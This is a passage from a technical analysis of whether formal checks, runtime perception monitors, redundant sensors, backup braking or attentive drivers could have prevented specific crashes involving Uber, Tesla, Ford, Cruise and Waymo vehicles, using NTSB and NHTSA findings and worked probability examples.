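The table applies the standard from the first section to formal checks before each crash. The second column is based on what the makers told investigators or regulators, because none has published its full specification.

| Crash | Did the system do what its maker intended? | Requirement that would have exposed the problem | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Yes | Keep past positions when the label changes | Would have found it with this requirement, but not against Uber's own design |
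| Williston | Yes | Brake for crossing vehicles | Would not have caught it |
| Delray Beach | Yes, by Tesla's account | Brake for crossing vehicles | Would not have caught it, though a log check might have shown unstable tracking |
| San Antonio | Yes for cruise control, unclear for emergency braking | No hands-free driving at speeds where the car ignores stopped vehicles | Would have confirmed a known limitation |
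| Philadelphia | Yes for cruise control, unclear for emergency braking | As for San Antonio | Would have confirmed a known limitation |
| Culver City | Unclear | Do not speed up just because the car ahead has left the lane | Open |
| Mountain View | No, it left its lane | Stay in the lane even when the markings are poor | Probably would not have caught it |
| Cruise, first impact | Unclear | Assume that a pedestrian who drops out of tracking is still nearby | Probably would not have caught it |
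| Cruise, dragging | Yes, given what it had recorded | Stay put after hitting a person | Would not have caught it under Cruise's rules |
| Waymo, school buses | No | Stay stopped while the signals are active | Probably would have caught it, if the rules are in conventional code |

A proof about the steering code would have assumed that the car had located its lane correctly, but at Mountain View it had not.

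### Crossing trucks

The systems in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes were not required to brake for crossing traffic, so formal verification would have found no violation. The Williston crash also shows a limit of checking object lists, because the Model S never registered the truck. A formula that begins "for every reported object" is automatically true when no objects are reported, so a check of label consistency would have passed until the impact.

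A monitor can work from the camera image instead of the object list. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) converts each image into a list of numbers, measures how close it is to a set of target images, and applies temporal logic to the distances. A trailer across the road could then count as a match even if the object list were empty, but only if someone had thought to include a picture of a trailer among the target images.

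Delray Beach is a little different, because Tesla said that its vision system did not detect the truck consistently. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) includes a requirement that fits this closely. An object reported with more than 80% confidence, away from the edges of the image, must also have been in the previous frame with more than 70% confidence. The program can check this while a car drives, in about half a millisecond per frame with ten objects. Running this check on Tesla's recordings of earlier drives might have shown that the system tended to lose crossing trucks. But it would have been evidence about tracking, and the car would still have had no instruction to brake.

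### Stationary cars

Ford's BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving up to 80 mph, but above 65 mph the cruise control did not slow for stationary vehicles. If Ford had also required the cruise control to slow for a stopped car whenever hands-free driving was on, the three statements would contradict one another. An automatic solver would give 66 mph as an example, and so would anyone who read the statements together. But Ford had not written that requirement, and it had chosen the 65 mph cutoff on purpose.

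A requirement can also be worded in a way that hides the failure. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) analyses the hazards of automatic emergency braking and derives the constraint that the car must always keep a safe distance from the "MIO", the most important object ahead. In Philadelphia, Ford's software selected the moving Genesis and then nothing. If evaluated on that selection, the constraint would have held until the Elantra appeared 0.4 seconds before impact. To be useful, the requirement has to refer to the objects that are actually on the road, and someone then has to identify them by other means.

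### Robotaxis

For almost two seconds before the Cruise car first hit the pedestrian, it tracked her only intermittently. The STPL requirement about vanishing objects would probably have flagged this, but only when the log was checked afterwards. To prevent the crash, Cruise would have needed a rule that the car slows down when it loses track of a nearby pedestrian in plain view. Proving that the car follows this rule would not require anyone to foresee a second car throwing her into the lane. But tracks often drop out briefly, and a robotaxi that slowed each time would be a nuisance at every busy crosswalk, so Cruise would probably not have adopted the rule.

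As with the reset at Tempe, a proof that the software followed Cruise's own design would have succeeded without preventing the dragging. The rule that a car must not move after hitting a person is short and easy to check, but someone had to adopt it as a requirement before the software could be checked against it.

Waymo's school bus failures are the best case for formal methods, because the law had already supplied the requirement. Let *s* mean that the car is stopped for a school bus and *b* that the bus's signals are active. Using ○ for "at the next moment", the rule is

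$$\Box\big((s\wedge b)\Rightarrow \bigcirc(s\vee\neg b)\big)$$

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes earlier work that checks driving decisions against formalised traffic rules, such as the rule that a stopped car must stay stopped until the signals end. The technique, model checking, uses a program to explore every state that a model of the software can reach.

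Such a check might have found the fault before the August 2025 release triggered it. The older feature already told a car to move if the software judged that it was blocking a bus. A model checker can let that judgement be true or false at any time, however unlikely. If the model had included both the stopping rule and the feature for clearing the way, the checker would have reached a state in which the car drives off with the signals still flashing. If Waymo's planner is largely a learned network, there may be no such rules to model, and the company would have to rely on tests.

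## Would out-of-distribution detection and runtime monitors have caught them?

Tests and proofs have to find a fault before release, and they can do so only if somebody has thought of the right scenario or requirement. A runtime monitor works while the car drives and has only seconds to detect a problem, but its designers do not need to have foreseen the exact cause.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks for unfamiliar inputs. A consistency monitor checks for outputs that contradict one another, which can happen even when the input is familiar, so it could catch failures that an OOD detector would miss.

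### Scores and thresholds

An OOD detector turns each input into a single number. The simplest kind uses the classifier's own confidence. If the network gives class *k* a probability *p*ₖ(*x*) for image *x*, the score is

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

One way to detect unfamiliar images is to subtract the network's highest class probability from 1 and treat a high score as a warning. An image that the network labels "car" with a probability of 0.98 scores 0.02. If the network instead divides its probability between car (0.40), bicycle (0.35) and pedestrian (0.25), the image scores 0.60. This method can miss unfamiliar images because networks can be very confident about images unlike anything in their training data.

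Another kind uses the list of numbers φ(*x*) that the network computes internally just before it picks a label. Engineers record the average list μₖ for each class and the spread Σ around the averages. The score is the distance from a new input to the nearest average:

$$s(x) = \min_k\, (\varphi(x)-\mu_k)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\varphi(x)-\mu_k)$$

The Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training examples hardly vary.

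Either detector raises an alarm when *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers usually choose τ using ordinary images held out of training. Researchers often set it so that 95% of those images score below it, so one ordinary image in 20 raises a false alarm.

An out-of-distribution score measures how unfamiliar an input is, so it can miss errors on images that are close to the training data. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which small additions to a stop sign made a network classify it as a speed limit sign. A detector that scores each reported object also cannot flag an object that perception misses completely. Scoring the whole image avoids this problem, but a car 64 metres away takes up only about 3% of the width of the image from a camera with a 50-degree field of view, so it may barely affect the score.

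### Checks that compare outputs

The label formulas in the previous section are consistency checks, and PerceMon can run similar ones during a drive. Such checks can produce false alarms. PerceMon's example requirement is that an object reported with high confidence must also have been in the previous frame, and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van can violate it even when every sensor is working.

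Other checks compare separate modules. If the camera reports three obstacles and the lidar reports four in the same area, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, adapted a result from the theory of multiprocessor computers to this problem. To identify up to *t* faulty modules among *n*, a system needs

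$$n \ge 2t+1$$

and at least *t* other modules must test each one. Three modules can therefore be enough to identify one fault. But if five modules stand in a ring and each tests only the next, the system can still identify only one fault, because each module has a single tester.

However, modules can agree and still be wrong. If the camera and the lidar both miss the same object, comparing their outputs will not reveal the error.

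### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

Suppose a monitor makes ten checks a second and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of them. In an hour of driving, that makes

$$10 \times 3600 \times 0.001 = 36$$

false alarms. At the 5% rate common in research there would be 1,800. To get down to one false alarm in 100 hours, the monitor could be wrong in only about one check in 3.6 million.

Waiting for three alarms in a row would probably remove few false alarms, because frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, and a reflection that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next. If the errors were independent, waiting would leave one false alarm in about 28,000 hours. If instead each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the following frame, the 36 false alarms come in about 3.6 separate episodes, and 2.9 of those last at least three frames. Waiting then removes only a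 fifth of the episodes and delays the response by 0.2 seconds, or about six metres at 70 mph.

The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. Even one needless emergency stop in 100 hours may be too many on a busy highway. A driver might tolerate a small symbol lighting up 36 times an hour, but would soon ignore it.

### Were the inputs unusual?

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) review the Uber, Tesla and Cruise crashes in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey mostly about language-model agents. They conclude that the crashes are a reason to use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection with a conservative fallback, such as a safe stop, and they also recommend runtime safeguards and tests of rare events. OOD detection is meant for the failures of learned models on unfamiliar inputs, and only some of these crashes fit that description.

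People pushing bicycles are common in cities, but Elaine Herzberg may still have been somewhat unusual for Uber's network, whose training data is not public. Uber's system already marked unfamiliar objects crudely with the label "other", and it treated her as stationary whenever it used that label. An OOD alarm that triggered the same rule would have changed nothing, because the system lacked a suitable fallback for unfamiliar objects.

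The inconsistent labels were much stronger evidence that something was wrong. A monitor that could match each relabelled object to the earlier one, and that raised an alarm at the third label change, would have raised it at least 2.7 seconds before impact. The last moment to begin a full stop within Uber's limits was about 2.1 seconds before impact.

Even gentle braking might have prevented the collision. If the SUV had begun braking at 3 m/s² at that point, it would have arrived about half a second later, allowing for Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up. The police calculated that Herzberg needed another 0.4 seconds to walk clear. An alarm for the operator alone would have been less useful, because somebody who had just looked up and took 1.5 to 2 seconds to respond would have had about a second left to brake.

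Williston is the Tesla crash that best fits the argument for OOD detection, because the side of a trailer was unfamiliar to a vision system trained on the rear ends of vehicles. A detector that scored the whole image might have reacted in time to alert the driver, who could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds. Without the images, no one can tell whether the score would have crossed the threshold. The same detector would presumably have raised alarms for many trucks crossing other roads harmlessly.

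Tesla's account of the Delray Beach crash suggests that the system's outputs were inconsistent. But the front of the truck reached the middle of the Tesla's lane only about 2.8 seconds before impact. Unless the tracking had become unstable while the truck was leaving the driveway, an alarm would have come too late for the driver to stop. The car would have had to brake by itself, which Tesla had not required it to do.

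The two Fords hit the backs of stopped cars, which are among the most common objects that any driver-assistance system encounters. A detector sensitive enough to flag a car on a lit highway at night would probably flag much of the other traffic too. The Cruise pedestrian, by contrast, was an unusual input as she tumbled over another car and fell into the robotaxi's lane.

### Experiments with a perception monitor

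In 2022, Antonante and colleagues tried out a consistency monitor on Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator. The simulated car had a lidar, a radar and a forward camera. Each sensor had its own obstacle detector, and a fourth module fused the results. The monitor compared every pair of the four obstacle lists in the area that both covered, using three tests:

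- a missed or phantom obstacle: the two lists contain different numbers of obstacles
- a wrong position: two matching obstacles are at least 2.5 metres apart
- a wrong label: two matching obstacles have different classes.

The monitor ran these 18 tests every 0.3 seconds. The researchers compared several ways of using the results to identify which module or list was at fault. The most accurate was a factor graph, a probabilistic model that combines all the test results with how often each fault occurs. It took less than four milliseconds, as did most of the alternatives.

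They ran ten scenarios at different times of day and in different weather. In one, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle, as in the Culver City crash. Another recreates a crash in Taiwan in which a Tesla hit an overturned truck.

The factor graph correctly classified 93.3% of possible faults as present or absent. It did better on the obstacle lists (96.7%) than on the modules that produced them (83.0%). These figures somewhat overstate how well it detects faults, because they also count the cases where it correctly reported no fault. In the comparison of precision and recall, 85% of the faults it reported were real, and it found 67% of the faults that occurred.

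Deciding only whether anything was wrong was easier. Most methods found over 80% of the faulty moments, and over 90% of their alarms were correct. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed was right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the factor graph, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. But the researchers designed the scenarios to cause faults, so a larger share of the alarms would be false on ordinary roads, where real faults are rarer.

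A separate scenario tested how much warning the monitor could give. A deer crossed the road, and the radar detected it but the camera did not. The first alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car, travelling at about 19 mph, needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The alarm then stopped for a few metres because the deer had left the radar's field of view and both the camera and the lidar missed it. In ten repetitions, under conditions that included rain, fog and darkness, the monitor gave an average warning of 7.54 seconds and raised no false alarms.

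The warning was long because the speed was low. At 19 mph, a vehicle travels about 60 metres in 7.19 seconds. If the sensors first disagreed at the same distance at 70 mph, the warning would shrink to 1.9 seconds, less than the 2.2 seconds of warning needed to stop in time when braking at 7 m/s².

The theoretical guarantees also depend on how reliable the tests are. If every test always fails when there is a fault, this monitor is guaranteed to identify up to five simultaneous faults. If a test may pass when everything it compares is faulty, the limit drops to three. The weakest assumption the researchers considered gives no guarantee, and they used it for their non-probabilistic method in the experiments.

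### Tesla's detector in glare, fog and dust

The fullest public evidence about such a monitor on real roads comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a partial automation system that a driver must supervise. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone, it developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars. The system is meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and alert the driver. NHTSA's questions about training examples of fog, glare and dust suggest that it detects known conditions rather than OOD inputs in general, but its designers face the same problem of where to set the threshold.

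Monitoring worked poorly in glare and fog, even though these should be a good case for a monitor of this kind because the input itself is abnormal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

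The victim of the fatal crash, on November 28, 2023, was a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Tesla submitted its report on the crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes. The evaluation took 17 months, about twice the agency's target. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and added six recent incidents.

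Tesla judged that the updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. By the company's own account, the update would not have helped in the other six, and "affected" could mean an earlier alert that still came too late. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and the updated version.

But the nine crashes do not show how often the detector works, because there is usually no crash to report when it alerts a driver in time. The count may also be incomplete, since Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all such crashes.

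An alert also has to come early. At 70 mph, a driver who takes two seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs the alert about 130 metres before the obstacle, or 4.2 seconds away at that speed. If fog limits the view to 60 metres, the alert must come before the obstacle is visible, so the detector has to react to the fog itself. In the same fog, that driver could stop within 60 metres only at about 41 mph or less, so slowing the car as visibility falls would make sense even if the driver got the alert.

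In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2, 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the figures needed to judge the detector, including its thresholds and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, for both the old and new versions. NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to recognise that something is obscuring the view, alert the driver and disengage. It asked about changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether these changes caused more misses.

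According to the letter, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. These changes made the alert less intrusive but did not improve the detector. Frequent false alarms could explain them, but Tesla's reasons are not public, and NHTSA has asked for them. A driver who is looking elsewhere is likely to miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA also asks about public statements that could have made drivers less watchful, such as Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

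Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA has asked which cars have it and whether it would have improved detection in the crashes. The agency has also requested material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which is relevant to whether a second kind of sensor would have helped.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. In early December the investigation was still open, and NHTSA had not announced a recall. An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, as Jalopnik notes, but NHTSA has until September 2027 to meet its 18-month target for completing this one.

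### Verdicts

The table separates unusual inputs from conflicting outputs and gives the timing where the record allows.

| Crash | Was the input unusual? | Did the outputs conflict in time? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Perhaps slightly | Yes, at least 2.7 seconds before impact | A consistency monitor would have detected it; open whether Uber would have let the car slow down |
| Williston | Yes, for this network | No sign of it | Open for an OOD detector; a consistency monitor probably would not have caught it |
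| Delray Beach | Unclear | Probably too late | Probably would not have caught it |
| San Antonio | No | Unknown | Open for a consistency monitor; an OOD detector probably would not have caught it |
| Philadelphia | Probably not | No, only 0.4 seconds before impact | Probably would not have caught it |
| Culver City | Perhaps, a fire truck at an angle | No sign of it until 0.49 seconds before impact | Probably would not have caught it |
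| Mountain View | Perhaps, poor lane markings | Unknown | Open |
| Teslas in glare, fog and dust | Yes | Unknown | Tesla's detector did not catch them; its update may have affected three of nine |
| Cruise, first impact | Yes | Yes, up to 2 seconds before impact | Would probably have detected it; open whether the car would have braked |
| Cruise, dragging | Yes | Yes, but the car moved almost at once | A monitor cut the dragging short but did not prevent it |
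| Waymo, school buses | No | No | A perception monitor would not have caught it; a check of the traffic rule probably would |

In the Philadelphia crash, a monitor that compared obstacle lists would not have raised an alarm until the stationary car first appeared in the data. A monitor that compared raw radar echoes with camera data might have reacted sooner, but it would also have raised alarms for signs and bridges.

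At Mountain View, the car misjudged its lane, so the useful check would have been to compare the camera's estimate with a detailed map. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, about the width of a lane, and nothing in the public record shows that the car had a more precise way to check its position.

A monitor would have had up to 1.2 seconds between the Cruise car's first loss of tracking and its last chance to brake, which is enough time for a computer to respond but not a remote operator. The alarm would have helped only if the car had a rule to brake when it lost track of a nearby pedestrian.

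A runtime monitor did help during the dragging, because the mismatch in wheel speeds made the car stop sooner than it otherwise might have.

The school bus failures could have happened with ordinary images and object lists, so a perception monitor would not necessarily have raised an alarm. A monitor that checked planned movements against the traffic rule and could override the planner might have kept the cars stopped.

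## Would redundant sensors, backup braking or a human driver have prevented them?

When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, something else still has to stop the car, such as a second sensor, a separate braking system or a driver ready to brake. All the vehicles in these crashes had some backup, but it usually did not help because of how the designers had connected it or because it failed along with the system it backed up.

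### Either sensor or both

Suppose two sensors make independent errors, and each misses 5% of real obstacles and mistakes 1% of harmless objects for obstacles. Designers can make the car brake when either sensor reports an obstacle, or only when both do.

If one report is enough, the car misses an obstacle only when both sensors miss it, and it brakes needlessly when at least one of them is wrong:

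$$0.05^2 = 0.25\% \text{ misses}, \qquad 1-0.99^2 \approx 2\% \text{ false alarms}$$

If both must report, one miss is enough to stop the car from braking, but a false alarm needs two errors at once:

$$1-0.95^2 = 9.75\% \text{ misses}, \qquad 0.01^2 = 0.01\% \text{ false alarms}$$

| Rule for braking | Misses | False alarms | Needless braking per 10,000 harmless objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 1% | 100 |
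| Either of two | 0.25% | 1.99% | 199 |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.01% | 1 |
| Any two of three | 0.73% | 0.03% | 3 |

A second sensor can remove 95% of the misses or nearly double them, depending on the rule for combining the two sensors' outputs. Adding a third sensor and taking a majority vote reduces both misses and false alarms, which is one argument for fitting robotaxis with lidar, radar and cameras.

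Ford's emergency braking worked much like the "both" rule. According to the NTSB, it needed high confidence from the radar and camera together, whereas the collision warning could sound on radar alone for a moving object. In Philadelphia, the radar probably detected the stopped Elantra just before impact, but the NTSB thinks the system may not have accepted the detection without the camera. Requiring both sensors therefore reduced needless braking but made a miss more likely. The Teslas at Williston and Culver City had a stricter version of the same rule.

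Ford had reason to do this, since a car that braked hard for 199 of every 10,000 signs and bridges would be unusable and probably dangerous. The "either" rule also wouldn't have saved anyone in Philadelphia if the radar's first usable echo really came that late.

A designer can also match how hard the car brakes to the strength of the evidence. The car might slow gently when one sensor reports an obstacle and brake hard only when both do. Slowing at 2 m/s² for five seconds reduces its speed by 22 mph and gives the second sensor more time to confirm or reject the report. Needless slowing annoys people and can surprise the driver behind, but it does much less harm than a needless emergency stop.

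### Sensors that share a tracker

Sensor errors are rarely independent. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of obstacles, and one of those five percentage points comes from conditions that make both sensors fail, such as an odd shape half hidden behind another car. The "either" rule then misses about 1.2% of obstacles, instead of the 0.25% it would miss if the errors were independent. Adding more sensors with the same weakness can't bring that below 1%.

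Sensors can also work correctly but pass their data to a component that fails. At Tempe, the radar and the lidar both detected Elaine Herzberg in good time, but Uber's software combined the sensors' data to give her one label and used it to predict her path. The NTSB notes that the software gave priority to more recent detections, which may be why the lidar's first label replaced both the radar's label and the radar's estimate of her speed. When the label changed again later, the software discarded her past positions, whichever sensor had supplied them.

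The effect of a shared component is easy to calculate. If two sensors under the "either" rule miss 0.25% of crossing pedestrians, and the shared tracking software mishandles 2% of those they detect, the whole system fails in

$$1-(1-0.0025)(1-0.02) \approx 2.2\%$$

of cases. Adding a third sensor reduces this only to 2.01%. The 2% is invented, but at Tempe a second lidar would have been a poor investment for the same reason.

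A second tracker would have been more useful, even one that used the same lidar. It could have ignored object labels and used Herzberg's recent positions to project her path into the SUV's lane. The SUV would still have needed a rule for what to do when the two trackers disagreed.

Uber did use this sort of cross-checking to keep the car on its route. Its software continually compared the lidar's view of the surroundings and the vehicle's own motion with a detailed map, which the NTSB calls "continuous and redundant verification". Uber had no equivalent check on where other people were going.

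Ford's cars had a similar weak point. Cruise control, collision warning and emergency braking were separate functions with separate rules, but they relied on the same forward camera and radars. The camera software's failure to recognise the Elantra therefore weakened all three.

### Volvo's emergency braking

The Volvo XC90 in the Tempe crash had a factory-fitted backup, City Safety, which could warn the driver and brake for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. It used Volvo's own radar, camera and software, so it did not depend on Uber's tracker, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving.

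Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons for disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. Volvo also hadn't designed the brake module to choose between two braking commands, so nobody could be sure what it would do if both systems issued one. These problems were real but solvable, and they show that even separate systems can share a radio band and a set of brakes. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority in which circumstances.

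Volvo's simulation of 20 versions of the crossing suggests that City Safety would have worked well. The system recognised at 50 metres that Herzberg was on a collision path. It sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the 20 versions, the SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

This apparently strong result needs some caution because Volvo made the car and took part in the investigation. The model also assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The NTSB gives a top speed of 43 mph for City Safety's pedestrian and cyclist functions, but 1.4 seconds before impact the SUV was going slightly faster. It also states that the system could reduce speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist, whereas slowing from over 43 mph to under 10 mph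 requires a reduction of more than 33 mph. The report does not explain the difference.

Even the lower figure would probably have been enough to prevent the collision. The SUV covered about 26 metres in its last 1.4 seconds. If it had braked at 9 m/s² until it had lost 28 mph and then rolled on at the remaining 16 mph, it would have reached the point of impact about one second later. The police calculated that Herzberg needed only another 0.4 seconds to get clear.

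Tests by other organisations support the same conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of car at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. In earlier Euro NCAP tests, a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph.

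The warning could also have helped, though less. The operator was still looking down when it would have sounded. If she had taken 1.5 to 2 seconds to respond, she would have had half a second to one second left to brake. The results of Volvo's simulation did not depend on any action by her.

City Safety meets the standard in the first section better than any other method at Tempe. It covered pedestrians at night, had a criterion for danger, and would have acted by itself in time. Uber replaced it with a system that in some respects braked less well. Federal rules did not require emergency braking, so switching City Safety off broke no safety standard.

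Leaving City Safety on would have allowed either it or Uber's software to brake the car, so there would have been more needless braking than with Uber's software alone. Volvo already sold City Safety to the public, which makes the extra false alarms easier to accept than those of a prototype.

### Tesla removes its radar

From mid-2021, Tesla built cars without a forward radar and relied on cameras. Elon Musk had given the main reason on Twitter that April, arguing that when radar and vision conflict, the car has to rely on one of them, and that vision is much more precise. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI team, showed examples at a computer-vision conference in June. In one, the radar repeatedly lost track of a car that was braking hard, and in another it contributed to needless slowing near a bridge.

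This argument has some merit. Under the "both" rule, a poor second sensor can cancel a good one's detections. In the example above, removing it lowers the miss rate from 9.75% to 5% but raises the false alarm rate from 0.01% to 1%. The remaining sensor would have to produce a hundredth as many false alarms to bring that rate back to 0.01%.

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into needless braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints. We would expect such complaints from the arithmetic, but they are weak evidence about the cause, and some of the 2021 cars still had radar.

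The better evidence against Tesla's decision to drop radar is the nine crashes in NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving. They happened in conditions that impair cameras, such as glare, fog and dust, and Tesla's system for detecting degraded camera visibility gave drivers little or no warning. Radar is most useful as a backup when it works in such conditions.

Nobody has published crash rates in fog for otherwise similar Teslas with and without radar, so the size of the loss is unknown. It probably depends on the obstacle. Radar would have had a good chance of tracking a moving car in fog. It would have been less useful for a stopped car, because software often discounts stationary echoes, and for a pedestrian, because people reflect radio waves weakly. The one fatal crash among the nine killed a pedestrian.

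Both cars in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes had radar, but their emergency braking wasn't designed for crossing traffic, so the crashes show only that fitting a radar is not enough. They are little evidence of what a car loses without radar in fog, because weather was not the problem in either crash. They therefore don't settle the argument over radar in Tesla's favour.

### The person behind the wheel

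Uber, Tesla and Ford all relied on a human to catch what the software missed. The table compares these people and the systems meant to keep them attentive. The last column gives a rough upper limit on how long an attentive driver would have had to notice the hazard.

| Crash | State of the driver | Monitoring | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Streaming a television show on her phone | A camera that recorded but gave no alerts | 2 to 4 seconds |
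| Williston | Inattentive; hands rarely on the wheel | Steering-wheel force | At least 7 seconds |
| Delray Beach | Inattentive; Autosteer on for 10 seconds | Steering-wheel force; no warning due yet | About 3 seconds, more if he noticed the truck in the driveway |
| San Antonio | Looking at the navigation screen | Gaze camera; alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 12 seconds |
| Philadelphia | Drunk and probably using a phone | Gaze camera; alert 26 seconds before impact | Up to 5 seconds |
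| Culver City | Inattentive | Steering-wheel force | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Mountain View | Probably playing a phone game | Steering-wheel force | Unclear |
| Cruise | Nobody in the car | Remote staff, connected within about 5 seconds | – |

An attentive driver could have prevented several of these crashes. At Tempe, the SUV was still leaving a curve when its radar first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a curve don't usually look that far to the side. The SUV reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. In San Antonio, the driver ahead of the Ford noticed the stopped Honda and changed lanes.

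Tesla used steering-wheel force to monitor drivers' attention, but it is a poor measure because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message or watch the road with no hands on the wheel. The NTSB notes that during the Williston trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

Uber's inward-facing camera recorded the operator, who spent 34% of her driving time on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue, one lap before the crash. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Yet Uber knew about the problem, because it had identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

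Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash, after introducing a tablet that made it easier to note unusual events. Removing the second operator allowed the company to put more cars on the road. The second operator had used a laptop to follow the car's path and record events, and so did not watch the road constantly. But a second operator might well have noticed the hazard, and it seems very unlikely that the first would have streamed a show for 39 minutes with a colleague in the next seat.

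### Ford's five-second timer

Ford's gaze camera was a clear improvement on measuring steering-wheel force, but its rules were lenient. The first alert came after a driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, and a look ahead of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this for a whole trip without an alert, while watching the road only 4% of the time. At 75 mph, the car travels about 160 metres in each 4.8-second gap.

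The San Antonio driver's behavior was less extreme. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system rated him as attentive throughout.

The NTSB wants Ford to count repeated short glances away from the road, as Euro NCAP does. Euro NCAP expects a warning after the driver looks away for three seconds at once, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period. It also requires that the count reset only after the driver looks at the road for two full seconds.

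The longer reset might have mattered most for this driver. Ford's system alerted him eight seconds before impact, when the Honda was in plain view about 270 metres ahead. He must have looked up, at least briefly, and then gone back to the screen. If the system had kept warning him until he had watched the road for two seconds, he would have been much more likely to see the stopped car. A three-second threshold would also have brought the alert forward to 10 or 13 seconds before impact, depending on where he was looking.

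None of this would have helped much in Philadelphia. The driver's eyes pointed forward throughout the last five seconds before impact, and the system rated her as attentive with high confidence. An image from two seconds before impact shows what looks like a phone in her left hand, above the steering wheel. Investigators had one of their own men sit in another Mach-E and look at a phone held in that position. The system recorded him as looking through the windshield.

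She was also drunk, with a blood alcohol concentration that the NTSB estimated at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Ford had designed the monitor to detect distraction, not impairment.

### Whose failure was it?

The NTSB's statements of probable cause usually begin with the inattentive driver, which is a defensible reading of a single crash. The operator at Tempe was watching television at work, the Philadelphia driver had been drinking, and both companies had told drivers to watch the road. Many other people use these systems without causing a fatal crash.

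But the same reports contain most of the evidence that such inattention is predictable. The NTSB calls the Tempe operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and says that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. It cites Davies and Parasuraman (1982), who found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Improving the software can therefore make the driver a worse backup. If a company halves the number of hazards its software misses and the reassured driver then looks away twice as much, the software and driver together miss about as many hazards as before.

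People who are watching the road can still miss hazards when hazards are rare. In laboratory tests by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), which the NTSB describes, viewers of very short driving clips missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one. Victor and colleagues (2018) found that some drivers notice a hazard but fail to act because they expect the car to deal with it, a problem that a gaze camera cannot detect.

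Design and marketing influence how much people trust the car. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of partly automated cars from three manufacturers. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by make. This gap suggests that inattention depends on more than individual character, although different brands may also attract different buyers.

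There is also little evidence that a driver using partial automation is safer than a driver with ordinary safety features. Cicchino (2024) found that Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation did not have a lower crash rate than similar cars that had only features such as collision warnings and emergency braking.

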